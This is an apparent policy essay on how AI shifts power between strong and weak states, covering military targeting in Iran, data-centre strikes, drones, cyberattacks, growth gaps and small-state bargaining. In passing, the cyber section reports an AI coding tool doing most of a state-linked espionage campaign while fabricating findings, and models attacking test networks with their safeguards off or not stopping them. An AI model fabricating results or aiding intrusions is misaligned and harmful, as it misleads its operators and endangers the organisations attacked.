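The stronger state's own casualties matter most if Mack is right. American drones have struck militants in Somalia since 2011, and few Americans have died there or paid the campaign much attention. AI has not clearly made such campaigns safer for people on the ground. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

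AI is likely to help a strong state more with punishing a weak state than with ruling it. Software cannot occupy a town, so a power that wants to run a port or install a government that people obey still needs its own people or local allies there. But many demands, such as changing a vote, cancelling a contract or removing a leader, do not require holding territory, and the threat of a bombing campaign or a raid may be enough to secure them.

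### Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. His vice-president took over, and the country remained formally independent.

How much AI contributed is unclear. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) mentions reports that the military used Anthropic's model Claude, and gives Maduro as an example of the unknown or moving targets that military AI can help to identify. Neither establishes what the software did or whether the raid would have failed without it. The United States also removed Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1989–90, using more than 20,000 troops and without comparable AI.

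There is much more evidence from Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The strikes on the first day killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American staff used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports in one program. The American military now relies on it widely, with more than 100,000 personnel using it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

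Maven can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. Albergotti writes that staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. AI explains only part of the pace, because the United States had been compiling its list of fixed targets for decades.

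The speed did not bring a quick victory. By July, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran, by then led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

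The politics of the war are consistent with Mack's argument. President Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November midterm elections. Faster targeting did not lower the price of oil or make it clearer to American voters when the war would end.

But Iran is a poor guide to what would happen to Fiji. Iran has about 90 million people, a large stock of missiles and drones, and a coast on a strait that carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. Its government has so far survived defying the United States, but its leader was killed and the country endured months of war. Most weak states have far smaller forces and no comparable way to hurt an attacker.

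### The dispute over the Minab school

On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The building had once been part of the military base next door. The New York Times (2026) reports that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed play areas and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target in its data.

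Many critics at first blamed AI. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list, and thought software that compared old and new images might have caught the mistake. Later reports gave both people and software a part:

- An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no link to the main military database.
- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
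- Some staff at the American headquarters expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), summarises these American reports.
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

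If these accounts are right, people made the original error, and a fast system passed it to users who trusted the system too much and checked too little. But the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, so outsiders cannot tell how much each failure mattered.

Iran has little power to make the United States explain itself, and a smaller country would have even less. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, because American forces had not done everything feasible to check the target. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that American officials did not answer the mission's requests for information. Trump had said in June that "mistakes are made".

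Such mistakes can also hurt the attacker. Arreguín-Toft argues that killing civilians tends to provoke resistance, and that bombing meant to break people's will usually strengthens it, as German bombing did in Britain. A system that produces targets faster than staff can check them could repeat the Minab error many times in a week.

### Data centres as targets

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near a third in Bahrain. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, said this was the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn reported that month that the outages affected banking and payments.

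In September, Amazon announced that the strikes had left it unable to recover data that customers had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones (groups of data centres meant to fail independently). Its Bahrain region was also effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Customers with another copy abroad could restart elsewhere. The Emirates is considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

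Both countries host American forces, so Iran had reason to attack them even without the data centres. The data centres gave Iran more targets, and the damage also disrupted bill payments for civilians. In March, Iran went on to name 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, as legitimate military targets.

Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) considers Iran's claim about the companies legally arguable. The American military is an Amazon customer, but it did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. A government that wants a foreign data centre on its soil should ask whether foreign armed forces will use it, but may not get an answer.

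The strikes also gave weaker states a way to hurt stronger ones. Iran could not easily reach data centres in Virginia, but it could reach American ones across the Gulf with drones that typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. As American companies put more computing power abroad, more of it will be within range of such drones. This also puts small host countries at risk, since the country that suffered most in this case was neither the attacker nor its enemy.

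### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine had almost no navy after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, yet its sea drones and missiles drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea. On land, its soldiers destroy vehicles worth millions of dollars with drones that cost a few hundred. By early 2026, Russia held only about a fifth of the country.

A pilot usually flies these drones by video and picks the target. In some models, software then locks onto the target and steers the last stretch, so the drone can still hit if jamming cuts its radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

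Finding targets without a pilot is harder. A Ukrainian developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because of camouflage. The same article cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Newer software is probably better, but these figures suggest that netting and fog could still help a weak army hide.

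Ukraine assembles most of its drones itself, but its war effort relies heavily on foreign governments and companies. Many of the drones' motors, batteries and cameras come from China, which has tightened its export rules on drone parts. European governments supply much of the money, and in December 2025 the EU agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion over two years. The army communicates through Starlink. The United States provides intelligence, but stopped for about a week in March 2025 while pressing Ukraine to negotiate.

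Ukraine also began the war with some 40 million people and a Soviet-era arms industry. A country like Moldova could buy the same drones but would struggle to replace thousands of them a day, or to find targets without someone else's satellites. It could buy commercial satellite images, but the seller might withhold them. Gupta notes that the American company Planet Labs did this in 2026 with its images of Iran and the surrounding region, at the White House's request.

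Russia has copied many of Ukraine's methods, and its larger economy can also make drones in huge numbers. Drones have not made Ukraine the stronger side, but they inflict extremely heavy losses on an army trying to take and hold land. A state that only wants to bomb its neighbour can keep most of its soldiers out of reach, while one that wants to occupy it has to send them where cheap drones can find them. Drones therefore help protect weak states from conquest, but offer much less protection against an attacker that only wants to force them to obey.

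### What one cyberattack did to Costa Rica

In April 2022, before today's AI tools existed, a criminal gang called Conti broke into the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry. It demanded $10 million, then $20 million. The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems, and traders had to clear goods on paper. The main systems stayed down for about two months. On 8 May, the day he took office, President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency, and he later said the attack had hit 27 public bodies. At the end of the month, another gang attacked the public health service, which switched off its digital patient records.

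Costa Rica is a well-governed country of about five million people. Its government could still make decisions after the attack, but for weeks it struggled to carry out some of the most basic ones. It refused to pay the ransom and recovered with help from Spain, Microsoft and the United States. The United States later gave it $25 million for computer security. Conti had announced its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but no public evidence shows that Moscow ordered the attack.

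Cyberattacks have rarely forced governments to give in. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that only about one in twenty led to a concession. The victim often doesn't know who is responsible or what they want, and the damage usually ends once technicians have repaired the systems. But most of the 192 operations were spying or minor disruption. Nobody has tested whether a small state would hold out if its customs, hospitals and payments failed together every month.

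### Why cheaper attacks hurt weak states most

Conti needed skilled people, whose time was scarce. That protected many poor governments, since a gang could earn more elsewhere. An attacker who wants money has reason to try only if

chance of success × gain from success > cost of the attempt

Suppose two small ministries would each pay a ransom of $20,000. One is poorly defended, and one attack in ten succeeds, so each attempt is worth $2,000 on average to the attacker. The other is well defended, and only one attack in a thousand succeeds, so each attempt is worth $20. If an attempt costs $10,000, attacking either ministry would lose money. If AI cuts the cost to $100, attacking the poorly defended ministry becomes profitable, but attacking the other would still lose money. Spies can make the same calculation, using the value of secrets instead of a ransom.

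Cyberattacks have come to require less human work. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool to spy on roughly thirty organisations, including government agencies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The model also made up some of its findings, so the operators had to check them, which slowed the operation.

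In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that the best public AI model had completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company. Eighteen months earlier, models had made almost no progress. A full attempt cost about £65, and no model finished the attack.

By July, some models could finish a similar test. British and American government testers gave several models a simulated corporate network with weak defences. A human expert would take about 20 hours to get through it. The open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

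A second test measured how well models could exploit recent flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did in about half the tasks. Software from a careful company was therefore still much harder for the open model to break into than a neglected network. But Moonshot has already released a newer version, and these results will soon be out of date.

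Open weights help both sides here, since a criminal can keep a downloaded model as easily as a government can.

### Basic security and scarce staff

In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to the news site CyberScoop. The attackers were faster and more persistent than before, and spent less, but they were not doing anything new. The agency added that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

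This is encouraging for a weak state, because good security practice does not require a frontier model. It means installing updates promptly, asking for a second proof of identity at login, closing unused accounts and keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach. These measures cost little compared with a data centre. The NCSC also noted in March that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

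Detecting attacks requires someone to watch for them, but a government with three technical staff may have nobody on duty at night. It may also need months to update the computers in every ministry. Advice to monitor and update systems is much easier to follow in London than in Tuvalu, and attackers who can run hundreds of attempts at once will find whichever ministry has fallen behind on updates.

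Defenders can use AI as well, but the best tools for finding and fixing software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, have gone first to selected companies and American agencies, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Weak states still benefit indirectly, because a company that fixes a flaw in its software sends the fix to customers everywhere. But attackers can study an update to learn what was wrong with the old version, and AI helps them do it faster. A ministry in Suva that takes three months to install an update is therefore easier to attack during that time than it was before the flaw was discovered, while a bank in New York that installs it the same evening is safer.

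## Whether the gap between states keeps growing

The hollowing-out argument depends on a few states keeping their lead in AI. If the lead shrinks, a weak state can wait a year or two and download most of what it needs. If the lead grows, an open-weight model on a local server may still handle the paperwork but become useless against better-equipped attackers, and a government that plans to catch up later may never do so.

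### How a lead could compound

A developer can use its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one. If better models make this work faster, the leading developer also improves fastest. It also earns the most, so it can buy more chips, and it can keep its newest model to itself for months before selling it.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from a research group that studies advanced AI, asks what this could do to whole economies. It assumes AI and robots that can do nearly all human work. A country could then spend its output on more machine workers, whose output would pay for still more of them. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. In the essay's simplified formula, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches, after *t* years,

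*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. One economy starts at size 2, growing at 5 percent a year, and another starts at size 1, growing at 2.5 percent. The first is three times as large as the second after 10 years, five times after 15 and 21 times after 19. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 20, so it has to break down before then. But a twofold lead could become overwhelming well before year 20.

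Income would move towards the leader too. Suppose a call centre in Fiji pays 500 people US$6,000 a year each to answer an Australian bank's customers, and the bank replaces them with an American model that costs $1 million a year. Fijian workers lose $3 million a year in wages, and their government loses the tax on them. The American company gets $1 million of that $3 million, and the bank keeps the rest.

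The United States can tax its AI companies and use the money to support people who lose their jobs. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that other advanced economies cannot tax those companies as easily and will not get a broad rollout of AI by default. They could lose the jobs that AI can do from anywhere, without gaining the tax revenue to help the unemployed or the productivity to make up for the lost income.

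Leicht expects the gap to grow quietly, with the United States outgrowing the other rich democracies a little faster each year. No single month's news would be bad enough to alarm anyone, and those democracies' governments would stay busy with other matters. Leicht is writing about middle powers, which at least have large companies and tax offices to respond with, and a weak state would have fewer options.

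For most poor countries, the claim about jobs is the weakest part of the argument. *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026) reports a World Bank finding that workers in rich countries are over three times as likely as those in poorer ones to have a job that generative AI might automate. A chatbot cannot do the work of a farmer in Mali, but the Philippines has much more to fear because its call centres and similar businesses employ well over a million people.

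### What a ten-year delay could cost

Countries with fewer jobs that AI can do also have less to gain from it at first. In 1800, income per person in Britain was about five times as high as in Mali. Today it is about 25 times as high, although Mali has long had access to most of the technology that made Britain rich. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay on the website of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that AI could widen such gaps again.

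The essay gives several reasons why poor countries would automate later. They have less office work, which AI can automate first. They pay higher interest on loans for machines, and often lack reliable electricity and managers who can reorganise a firm. Their low wages also make machines a poor investment. A robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Malawi's capital, Lilongwe, who costs $2,000.

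As machines get cheaper, automation eventually pays in Lilongwe too. In the essay's model, the delay is

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machine costs halve every three years and a country's ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times the leader's, that country will be about ten years behind the leader.

In the essay's central case, the leading economies automate fully over 15 years and eventually grow at about 18 percent a year, while poorer countries follow ten years behind. After 25 years, average incomes in the poorer countries are about a fifth of what they would have been with no delay. The arithmetic is plausible, since an economy growing at 18 percent becomes five times as large in a decade. Poor countries still become much richer, and if the delay stays at ten years, the ratio of rich to poor incomes stops rising once both groups grow at the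 same rate.

That last part may be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies, such as electricity. But growth of 18 percent requires robots that can do most physical work, and the essay concedes that its main point matters much less without them. It also cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) scenario in which high AI adoption adds only about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years.

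### From 20 to 1

A large gap between two economies changes greatly only when their growth rates differ widely. In the table, one economy (the leader) starts out 20 times as large as the other (the follower). Each year the ratio of their sizes is multiplied by (1 + the leader's growth rate) / (1 + the follower's growth rate).

| Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Ratio at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
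|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 20 | 38.6 | 74.5 |
| 4% | 3% | 20 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| 3.5% | 3.25% | 20 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| 3% | 5% | 20 | 16.5 | 13.6 |

The third row is closest to what the IMF expects. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF head Georgieva (2026) writes that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), estimates that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. The row assumes that both economies would grow at 3 percent without AI, and that AI adds half a point to the leader's growth and a quarter of a point to the follower's. On these assumptions, the world becomes more unequal, but so slowly that the balance of power barely changes.

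The fourth row is also realistic. Poorer countries have on average been catching up with richer ones since 2000, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington research group. But the group warns that AI could slow or reverse this.

Whether the gap keeps growing therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI makes the leaders' economies grow much faster than they ever have. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect this. The essay on catch-up growth replies that people who expected AI to become powerful have had a better record over the past five years than those who doubted it. That is a fair point about AI's capabilities, but people who were right about those can still be wrong about how fast economies will change.

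### The economy in 2026

Global growth has become much more concentrated. The IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* found that 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of it, down from 54 in April. The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). In July, a United Nations panel warned that uneven investment in AI could worsen global inequality (The News International, *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality*, 2026).

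AI explains at most part of the fall from 54 to 32 countries in six months, because the war in Iran was pushing up the price of oil over the same period. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the worst-placed countries are energy importers with few links to the technology industry, including many poor ones. Their fuel bills would put them in trouble even without AI.

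The IMF expects the economy of the United States, the leading AI producer, to grow more slowly than the world economy in 2026, by 2.3 percent compared with 3.1 percent. Much of the gain from AI so far has gone to countries that sell hardware, such as South Korea and Taiwan. *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that seven of the ten largest countries in AI-related trade are in the Asia-Pacific region. But most weak states sell no AI hardware, and IMF chief Kristalina Georgieva said in the speech covered by that article that the boom was bypassing most countries.

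### Why followers catch up

Most public services need a certain level of AI ability, and reaching that level takes less computing power every year. If the computing power needed keeps halving every eight months, as it has recently, it will fall to one sixty-fourth of today's amount in four years.

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) compares the leaders and their followers to two ends of a rubber band. Companies with closed models stretch the band by spending huge sums to reach a new level, and open models then snap back towards them. Späth, of the Austrian institute oiip, estimates that open models trail closed ones by three to six months, compared with more than six in early 2024.

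Developers behind the leaders catch up in large part through a technique called distillation. Engineers send a large number of questions to a leading model and train a smaller model on its answers and reasoning. The smaller model can come close to the leading one's performance at a fraction of the cost, because its developers do not have to rediscover everything. American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models this way. Few weak states have engineers who could distill a model, but they can use the resulting models for free when the Chinese companies publish them.

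Followers can also catch up outside AI, because they can copy discoveries that the leader has to make. This helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades, and Forethought finds it the most convincing objection to its own argument. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. If an American model taught German workers to build better robots, the robots and the factory would still be in Germany.

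Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to block many of its companies' most profitable sales. Forethought considers a group of countries more likely to attempt this than one country alone, for example if the United States and its allies extended their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

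The group would also have to be large. Countries that trade with one another grow together, so in the essay's model a leader that produces less than half of the world's output cannot outgrow all the others if they keep trading. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The estimate works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, since a share of 25 percent cannot itself rise that much.

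Copying may become harder. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do most of the research, few people will know the secrets, so hardly anyone could leak them or be recruited by spies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information to prevent distillation. Späth doubts that they can reliably prevent it, but calls the rubber band an equaliser only "for now".

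The gap in ability can also grow while the delay in months stays the same. If AI progress doubles in speed, a model six months behind the newest ones will trail them by twice as much as before. This matters most to a government whose attackers have the newest models.

### Slow institutions

AI could also improve quickly without changing economies quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep advancing fast, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may find promising drugs much faster, for example, while safety trials still take years.

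They also doubt that AI is about to take over its own development. Models have improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but much less at open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. These results could be out of date within months, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models. AI can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the questions, so the first step of the compounding argument does not need full automation.

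Physical limits could also slow AI's effects. Participants in an IMF workshop pointed to shortages of electricity and data centres, and to jobs that must be done in person. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a broader version of this argument in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The paper also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, despite how much they changed the world.

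This is a good reason to doubt that the United States will soon grow at 18 percent a year, but a much weaker reason to expect the gap between countries to close. If the pace of growth depends on institutions, countries with good ones will benefit first, and weak states often have slow courts, unreliable electricity and too few trained staff. Georgieva reports that advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries. The gap between Britain and Mali grew to 25 to 1 while technology spread slowly.

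The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that poor countries can benefit from AI without building huge models of their own. It recommends cheap tools that work by text message or on a basic phone, such as weather forecasts for farmers and help with lesson planning. Cerutti and colleagues find that better preparation for AI and better access to it would reduce the difference in growth between rich and poor countries, but probably not remove it.

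### The industrial revolution and conquest

Britain's industrial lead became a military one. By most estimates, China had the world's largest economy when Britain attacked it in 1839, but China lost, partly because Britain had better weapons and steamships that could tow warships up China's rivers. China had to give up Hong Kong and open its ports. France conquered the territory that is now Mali between about 1880 and 1898, long after the growth gap had opened.

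But conquest did not always depend on industrialization. The British East India Company began taking over Bengal in 1757, before Britain had steam-powered factories, by exploiting Indian rivalries and using soldiers mostly recruited locally. An economic gap made conquest easier and cheaper, but it was not the only cause.

Some weaker states also kept their independence. Japan had to accept unequal treaties in the 1850s, then bought and copied foreign technology so successfully that it regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 with modern rifles bought or received from several European countries, including Italy. But it did not keep up as well as Japan. Its weapons improved after 1896, but Italy's improved much more. In 1935 Italy invaded again, using poison gas and large numbers of aircraft, and conquered the country within eight months.

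A state today can copy a published AI model far faster than Japan could build a steel industry. The norm against conquest, which hardly existed for African states in the 1890s, also gives it some protection. But copying a model does not give a state aircraft or satellites, and the norm may be weakening. Ethiopia's experience is a warning to states that buy good technology once and then stop.

### What would settle the argument

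Several trends should look different depending on who is right.

| Trend | If the gap compounds | If followers keep up | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | The United States or China pulls away for several years | Poorer countries grow as fast or faster | The IMF expects 2.3% in the United States and 3.1% worldwide |
| Downloadable models | They fall further behind the best closed ones, including unreleased ones | The delay stays short and progress does not speed up much | The best is a few months behind public closed models |
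| AI research | AI systems run whole projects with little human help | People remain essential | Reviewers rejected the papers in Kapoor and colleagues' first tests |
| Use at work in poor countries | It stays many years behind | It catches up within a few years | An IMF study of Windows devices found lower use in poor countries |
| Payments abroad | Poor countries' spending on foreign AI grows faster than the exports it helps them produce | Their exports grow faster | Hard to measure, since trade statistics rarely separate AI services |

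Changes in AI research should be the earliest warning, because they would come before any change in national income. Growth rates are the most important evidence, but they become available late and also reflect other factors, such as oil prices. A weak state would be unwise to wait for them before arranging a backup.

If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, downloadable models could seem to be catching up when compared with public models, while falling further behind the unreleased ones. Outsiders would need reliable tests of the unreleased models to notice.

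### Richer but further behind

In the first row of the growth table, the smaller economy grows by 81 percent in 20 years, even as it falls from a twentieth of the leader's size to about a seventy-fifth. That growth could pay for better clinics, honest courts and enough technical staff for the country to run its own servers, which would help the government carry out its decisions. The leader's faster growth would not in itself reduce the smaller country's control over domestic matters such as schools.

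A country's ability to refuse a foreign demand depends on both its absolute capacity and its capacity relative to the leading state. If the leader withdraws a service, the harm depends mainly on how much the country uses it and what can replace it. The leader's size makes no direct difference, and a richer country can afford a better backup. The relative gap matters much more in a war or a cyberattack, because defences fail once they fall behind the attacker's weapons.

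A growing gap also makes pressure cheaper for the leader. Suppose it spends the equivalent of 1 percent of the smaller country's annual output on influencing that country's politics, openly or secretly. This costs the leader 0.05 percent of its own output at a ratio of 20 to 1, but about 0.013 percent at 74.5 to 1. An effort that once needed a parliamentary debate might become a minor item in one agency's budget, unless domestic law or limits built into future AI systems prevent it.

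The richer country can also outbid the poorer one for anything scarce. Fiji might train twice as many engineers as it does now and still lose most of them if Australian and American salaries rise much faster than its own. Richer countries could also outbid Fiji for chips when factories cannot make enough.

The smaller country's growth may also depend on the leader's AI. A government that became 81 percent richer by running its ports, clinics and tax office on one rented model would lose more than it would today if the supplier cut it off. But it could also more easily afford a second supplier and a tested backup.

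## Siding with a great power or balancing between two

A weak state cannot force the United States or China to supply it with AI, but it can offer such things as electricity, minerals, data or diplomatic support in exchange. The terms it gets depend on how much the supplier wants what the state offers and whether the state could buy from someone else.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, describes four strategies. A state can side with the US or China, hedge by buying from several suppliers, specialise in something the AI industry needs, or share the work with other states. Sharing requires partners, so the table covers only what a state can do alone.

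| Strategy | What the state gives up | What it gets | When the bargain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with a power | The rival's technology, and some freedom to set its own rules | Quick access to advanced AI without the cost of developing it | The power's priorities change, or the two countries fall out |
| Hedging | Money and staff time to run several systems, and the full trust of either power | The ability to change suppliers | A power demands a choice, or switching becomes too costly |
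| Specialising | Investment in other industries | A product that others need | The technology moves on, or a foreign company buys the business |

Writing for middle powers, Chatham House argues that hedging suits countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have enough experts to make American cloud services and local software work together. A government with three technical staff could not manage that combination, though it could keep a downloaded AI model as a backup.

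Specialising has made the Netherlands important, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But it has also led Washington to press the Dutch government to restrict some of ASML's sales to China, which it did in 2023. A country can also lose its speciality, as Britain did when it let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014.

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advises countries to look for what will still be scarce when intelligence is cheap, such as factories, industrial data or chipmaking equipment, and to bargain early, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. Few weak states have these assets, but the advice to bargain early applies to them too.

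### Older lessons about small states

Political scientists studied these bargains long before AI. Robert Keohane argued in *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971) that a small state can get a lot from a power that needs it. Portugal, for example, had an air base in the Azores that the United States wanted to keep using.

Peter Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) examined seven rich European countries that were too small to shut out foreign competition. They stayed open to it, while their governments, employers and unions negotiated over how to help the people it hurt. This suggests that a country's ability to withstand foreign pressure depends partly on its domestic institutions. Most weak states could not build such institutions quickly.

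The Icelandic political scientist Baldur Thorhallsson and his colleagues developed shelter theory, which holds that small states need a larger state or an international organisation to protect them. A protector can reduce the risk of a crisis, help during one and pay for some of the recovery, but it usually expects some influence in return.

Iceland's experience shows how such protection can end. The American air base at Keflavík had helped it win its fishing disputes with Britain, but US forces left in 2006. Two years later, as Iceland's banks were failing, the US central bank gave Denmark, Norway and Sweden emergency access to dollars, but not Iceland. This was partly for financial reasons, since Iceland's banks were enormous compared with its economy. But Iceland, without quarrelling with anyone, had also lost the base, which was what the United States had most wanted from it.

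### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has about 11 million people, cheap energy and some of the world's largest investment funds. Few countries without a frontier AI developer can offer as much, so the UAE's results are close to the best that such a country could expect from bargaining on its own.

The United Arab Emirates began by giving up Chinese partners. Its state-backed AI company, G42, divested from China to improve its chances of getting American chips, according to the business news service EnterpriseAM. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023, "We cannot work with both sides."

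In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States. The UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, it would reportedly invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar's worth of chips it received. Bloomberg's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) says some American officials still thought their country had got too little from the deal, particularly on China.

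Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, writes that the Commerce Department waited until November 2025 to let G42 and a Saudi company buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It attached strict security and reporting conditions. The first batch had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The US and the UAE also set up a working group to coordinate export controls and foreign investment screening, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.

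In July 2026, the United States stopped requiring licences for chip sales to the Emirati government and to approved companies, including G42. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes that no other Middle Eastern state has this status, not even Israel. The Commerce Department's reasons included Emirati help during the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). This fits Keohane's argument about useful allies.

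Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* suggests another possible reason. The UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. Nobody has shown that this influenced the decision, but a poor country could not have made such an investment.

Just Security finds that the UAE made no visible new concessions on China or Russia in July. But G42 had already given up its Chinese investments, so the final bargain looks better for the UAE than the whole process was.

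### Could the UAE still refuse?

In 2021, the UAE suspended talks on buying $23 billion of American fighter jets and other weapons, partly because of American demands about the Chinese company Huawei's role in its phone networks. Two years later, the Emirati AI company G42 was phasing out Chinese equipment to satisfy Washington. The UAE could get fighter jets from France, but nobody outside the United States could sell it advanced AI chips in large numbers.

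The UAE has moved towards American standards in chips and cloud services while keeping its trade with China, according to the analyst Mohammed Soliman, quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. An Emirati fund has also invested in a Paris data centre built around the French AI company Mistral, which gives the UAE a stake in a supplier outside the US and China.

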